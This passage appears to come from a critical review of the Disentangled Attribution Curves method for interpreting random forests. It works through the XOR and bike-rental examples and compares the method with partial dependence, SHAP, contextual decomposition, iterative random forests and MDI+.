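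The monk1 case also shows why the test needs other baselines. An analyst could give logistic regression the same information without training a forest, by adding a separate yes-or-no column for each value of the fifth feature. For features with many values, the standard options are binning and splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. The paper tests none of these, and it doesn't try a partial dependence curve in place of the DAC curve. That comparison would have shown whether the gain depends on DAC or whether any reasonable curve would produce it.

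Even a large gain would not show that the curve describes the forest, because logistic regression benefits from any column that helps predict the labels, and DAC builds its column from labels. A forest that had learned something false about a feature could still yield a useful DAC curve, because the label averages would partly correct the mistake. Training the logistic regression to reproduce the forest's predictions instead of the true labels would have tested more directly whether the curve captures what the forest learned.

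## Interactions, contextual decomposition and the Yu group's research programme

A curve for a single feature cannot show a rule that depends on two features at once, such as the match between two features in monk1, so DAC draws a heat map for pairs of features. Devlin and colleagues illustrate this with a medical example of the XOR rule, in which a tree predicts 1 if a patient has either fever or high blood pressure but not both, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the four combinations are equally common.

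| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure | Curve for fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fever | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fever | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Curve for blood pressure | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The outcome is 1 for half of the patients with fever and half of those without it, so the curve for fever is flat at 0.5. The same goes for blood pressure. When *S* contains both features, DAC applies all of the tree's rules, and the heat map shows the zeros and ones in the middle of the table. Devlin and colleagues describe the flat curves as "0 importance", although they lie at the average label, as the curve of an unused feature does.

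Disentangled Attribution Curves contrasts this with single-number scores, which it expects to give both features some importance. Permutation importance does, because shuffling either feature cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. For a patient with only a fever, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and SHAP gives each feature 0.25. Impurity importance may credit only one feature. If a single tree tests fever first, that split doesn't reduce impurity, so blood pressure gets all the credit. None of these scores shows that the features matter only in combination. SHAP interaction values do, since they give each feature 0 for its own effect and assign the whole 0.5 to the pair.

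Partial dependence also passes this test. Setting fever to either value for all patients gives an average prediction of 0.5, and setting both features gives the same zeros and ones as DAC. The example therefore shows an advantage of curves and maps over single numbers, but no advantage of DAC over partial dependence.

### Joint effects and interactions

A DAC heat map shows the joint effect of two features, which includes their separate effects. To isolate the interaction, we have to subtract the two single-feature curves and add back the average label, which the subtraction removes once too often:

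$$I(x_1,x_2)=f_{DAC}(x_1,x_2)-f_{DAC}(x_1)-f_{DAC}(x_2)+\bar{Y}$$

For a patient with only a fever, this gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. For a patient with both conditions, it gives 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Instead of doing this subtraction, Devlin and colleagues place the single-feature curves along the sides of the heat map and compare them by eye.

Even the subtraction can produce false interactions when features are correlated. The ten-point example with the label 10·x₁ + 10·x₂ has no interaction, and its DAC map correctly shows 0, 10, 10 and 20. But its single-feature curves run from 2 to 18, and the average label is 10. When both features are 1, the formula gives 20 − 18 − 18 + 10 = −6, and when both are 0 it gives 6. This happens because each curve includes part of the other feature's effect, so subtracting both removes too much. The same calculation with partial dependence, whose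 curves run from 5 to 15, gives 0 everywhere.

### The bike-rental study

Devlin and colleagues' main example with real data is a forest that predicts hourly bike rentals from Capital Bikeshare. The heat maps show the average, 188.7 rentals an hour, as white.

The curve for the hour of the day has two peaks, at commuting times. The curve for holidays shows fewer rentals on holidays than on other days. The heat map for the two features together shows a clear interaction. On holidays, when fewer people commute, the commuting peaks fade and rentals are highest in the middle of the day.

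Disentangled Attribution Curves describes the heat map for temperature and wind speed as largely a superposition of the two features' curves, with traces of small interactions. Rentals rise strongly with temperature, while wind has a smaller effect, with the most rentals in moderate wind. The supplement also reports that the temperature at which rentals peak shifts on holidays, and interprets this as a sign that people cycle on holidays only in very fair weather.

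These readings are plausible, but the raw data could produce the same pictures without a forest. Only a few percent of hours fall on holidays, so a leaf with no rule about holidays has a band that includes 0 (not a holiday) and excludes 1. Under Algorithm 1, every leaf that counts at 0 then averages all the ordinary hours, and every leaf that counts at 1 averages all the holiday hours. The two ends of the holiday curve are therefore the average rentals in the data, whatever the forest predicts. The map for hour and holiday is similarly close to a table of 48 raw averages, smoothed over neighbouring hours.

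The temperature curve also has the problem of correlated features. Warm hours tend to fall in the afternoon and in summer, so some of the rise may be due to the time of day or the season. A partial dependence plot of the same forest would have helped to check this, but the paper doesn't include one.

The study has no ground truth to check the curves against, so it relies on plausibility. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) criticizes researchers for showing a few hand-picked interpretations that look reasonable, and calls such evaluations limited and unfalsifiable. Three of the study's authors had little reason to rely on plausibility, because two had helped write that paper and the third had supervised the work.

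### Contextual decomposition

DAC's interest in groups of features and the word "disentangled" in its name connect it to contextual decomposition (CD), a method for neural networks. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced CD for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text word by word. The analyst chooses a phrase, and CD splits the network's output for that text into β, the part that comes from the phrase alone, and γ, the part that comes from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and the other words.

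One example is the phrase "used to be my favorite", from an online review. Earlier methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative, apparently because they mixed the word's own effect with that of its context. CD rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, extended CD to other kinds of networks. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer and keeps β + γ equal to the layer's actual output. A linear layer multiplies β and γ by its weights separately, and CD divides the layer's constant term between them in proportion to their absolute sizes. Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For this step, the rule is

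$$\beta_{new}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta),\qquad \gamma_{new}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta+\gamma)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

Suppose β is 2 and γ is −3. The total input is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0. The new β is 2 and the new γ is 0 − 2 = −2, which again sum to the output of 0. The chosen inputs keep a score of 2 because they would have produced an output of 2 on their own, and the other inputs get −2 because they cancel it.

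For LSTMs, Murdoch and colleagues divide the output differently, averaging over the orders in which the parts could be added, much as SHAP does. Applied to the same ReLU, this would give 1 and −1 instead of 2 and −2. Both pairs sum to zero, so an exact sum doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right. Singh and colleagues changed the rule because a direct extension of the original method performed poorly on deep image networks.

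Their paper also introduces agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which searches for important groups of features. It starts with single words or image patches and repeatedly adds neighbours. It scores each addition by subtracting the original group's CD score from the enlarged group's. In "not very good", ACD first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" makes the score negative. The paper calls this difference an interaction score, but it can be non-zero even when the added word contributes only its own effect. Isolating the interaction would require subtracting the added word's own score too.

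CD and DAC both use the model's internal structure to score a group of features that the analyst chooses. But CD accounts for the whole of a single prediction, while DAC averages labels over many training cases and has no equivalent of γ. For the patient with both fever and high blood pressure, the tree predicts 0, but DAC gives each feature 0.5, with no remainder to bring the total back to 0.

Devlin and colleagues write that CD, ACD and a related method follow a "similar intuition" of computing the importance of interactions explicitly, but they don't claim that DAC derives from CD. They leave extending DAC's ideas to neural networks for future work. A more practical link would be to use DAC inside ACD. Singh and colleagues point out that ACD's search procedure works with any method that can score groups of features. DAC can do this for forests, but neither paper tries the combination.

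In experiments by Singh and colleagues, people could use ACD's output to identify the more accurate of two networks. The DAC paper has no experiment with users.

### Finding interactions in forests

An analyst must choose which pair of features to plot in a heat map. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and DAC offers no way to search them. Yu's group had already developed a method for this problem in *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* (Basu, Kumbier and colleagues, 2017). The method starts with an ordinary forest, then trains another in which features with high Gini importance are more likely to be candidates for each split, and repeats this step several times.

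In the final forest, the method looks for groups of features that often appear together on the path to a leaf. It repeats the search on resampled data and gives each group a stability score based on how often it appears, which DAC doesn't do. In many simulated settings where an ordinary forest rarely revealed groups of more than two features, the method could recover rules involving as many as eight.

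The method was used to study which proteins work together in fruit-fly embryos to activate enhancers, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. Twenty pairs of proteins appeared in more than half of the resamples, and earlier research had reported physical interactions for 80% of them. This agreement is much stronger evidence than the bike-rental study, because it comes from outside the model and its training data.

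Basu and colleagues also plotted how the share of DNA sequences that were active enhancers varied with the levels of three proteins. When Krüppel was below the median, the share was under 10%, whatever the levels of Giant and Zelda. When Krüppel was above the median and the other two were also abundant, it reached 60%. These plots resemble DAC's heat maps, with a third feature added. An analyst could use iterative random forests to find a promising group of features and DAC to plot their combined effect, but Devlin and colleagues only cite the earlier method as related work.

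### The PDR framework

DAC was part of a wider interpretability project guided by the predictive, descriptive, relevant (PDR) framework, which Murdoch and colleagues had set out in January 2019, four months before the DAC paper. Its three criteria are predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the relationships in the data), descriptive accuracy (how faithfully an interpretation captures what the model has learned) and relevance (whether an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a problem they want to solve). A new method should improve at least one of these without unduly harming the others.

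DAC is a post hoc method, so it leaves the model's predictive accuracy unchanged and has to improve descriptive accuracy or relevance. To test descriptive accuracy, Murdoch and colleagues recommend simulations in which the researcher knows the process that generated the data. The model must also predict new data almost perfectly, because otherwise an interpretation that matches the true process may not match the model. The DAC simulations follow this design, but the AdaBoost models probably fitted too poorly to meet the accuracy condition.

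The framework paper recommends showing relevance by using a method to solve a real problem, as Basu and colleagues did. The bike-rental study mostly confirms what people would expect about commuting and weather. Devlin and colleagues also blur two of the criteria by explaining descriptive accuracy as how well one can describe a model to a relevant audience. That wording leaves out faithfulness to the model, and the main doubt about an average of labels is whether it is faithful.

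The group and other researchers have continued to use the framework. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) applies it to the group's methods for neural networks, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) makes it the first tier of a broader scheme for evaluating interpretations.

### Simpler models and newer forest scores

The framework paper also recommends a simple model over a complex one with a post hoc explanation whenever the simple model is accurate and relevant enough. Singh repeats this preference in the 2022 dissertation, much of which is about better rule-based models.

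One of these is FIGS (fast interpretable greedy-tree sums), which adds up the predictions of several small trees and so suits data with additive effects. For example, a single tree needs three splits to represent the label 10·x₁ + 10·x₂, while two trees can represent it exactly with one split each, and each split changes the prediction by 10. Another method, hierarchical shrinkage, pulls the prediction at each node of a tree towards the predictions at the nodes above it, which often improves accuracy on new data. Both are available in imodels, a Python package for interpretable models that had more than 700 GitHub stars by the time of the dissertation.

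DAC plays a much smaller part in this work. The dissertation lists the paper in its bibliography and appears to cite it only in a sentence about other methods for understanding interactions. Singh's slides for a talk on the same research, *Useful interpretations for machine learning in science & medicine*, have main sections on neural networks, distillation and rule-based models. Work with Devlin and Murdoch appears only on a backup slide headed "Random stuff", which doesn't name DAC.

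By contrast, CD led to further methods. In one, Singh and other colleagues used CD scores during training to penalize a network for relying on features that experts consider irrelevant. In one test reported in the slides, this raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.67 to 0.73.

The group also kept working on feature importance in forests, but mostly through scores. A month after the DAC paper, *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) addressed the bias of impurity importance (MDI) towards numerical features and those with many categories, which is worse in deep trees with small leaves. It proposed calculating importance with cases that the tree did not train on. DAC may have a milder form of this problem, because it averages the same labels that the training algorithm used to choose the splits.

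In *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) treat a tree as a linear regression. Each split becomes a column that records whether a case went left, right or never reached it. A regression on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions exactly, and each split contributes the change in the average label from one node to the next.

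In the bike-rental tree from the beginning, temperature contributes 140 to the prediction for a warm rush hour, and rush hour contributes 40. Unlike DAC values, these contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. But SHAP averages the gains over both orders of the features, while these contributions are the gains for only one order, so they depend on which feature the tree tests first.

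MDI+, the importance score Agarwal and colleagues propose, adds the original features as extra columns and uses a regularized regression to limit the influence of noise. In their tests, it was often more than 10% better than its closest competitor at identifying the features that affect the outcome. It also ranked genes more stably than other scores did in two cancer studies. Agarwal and colleagues say they want the scores to reflect the population behind the data, not just describe the model. DAC's use of labels would suit that goal better than it suits DAC's own stated goal.

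Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) adapt MDI+ to individual cases in *Local MDI+*. They compared it with TreeSHAP and two other methods on twelve datasets by retraining a forest on only the features that each method ranked highest for each case. With 10% of the features, Local MDI+ had an average rank of 1.25 out of four, against 2.83 for TreeSHAP. In simulations, it still ranked the true features first when their correlation with irrelevant ones reached 0.99. It also works for gradient boosting, and an analyst could plot its scores as a curve, as with SHAP.

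Neither MDI+ paper cites DAC or compares results with it, and other researchers appear not to have published any tests of DAC. But the newer scores don't replace DAC's heat maps, because Liang and colleagues leave the effect of interactions for future work.
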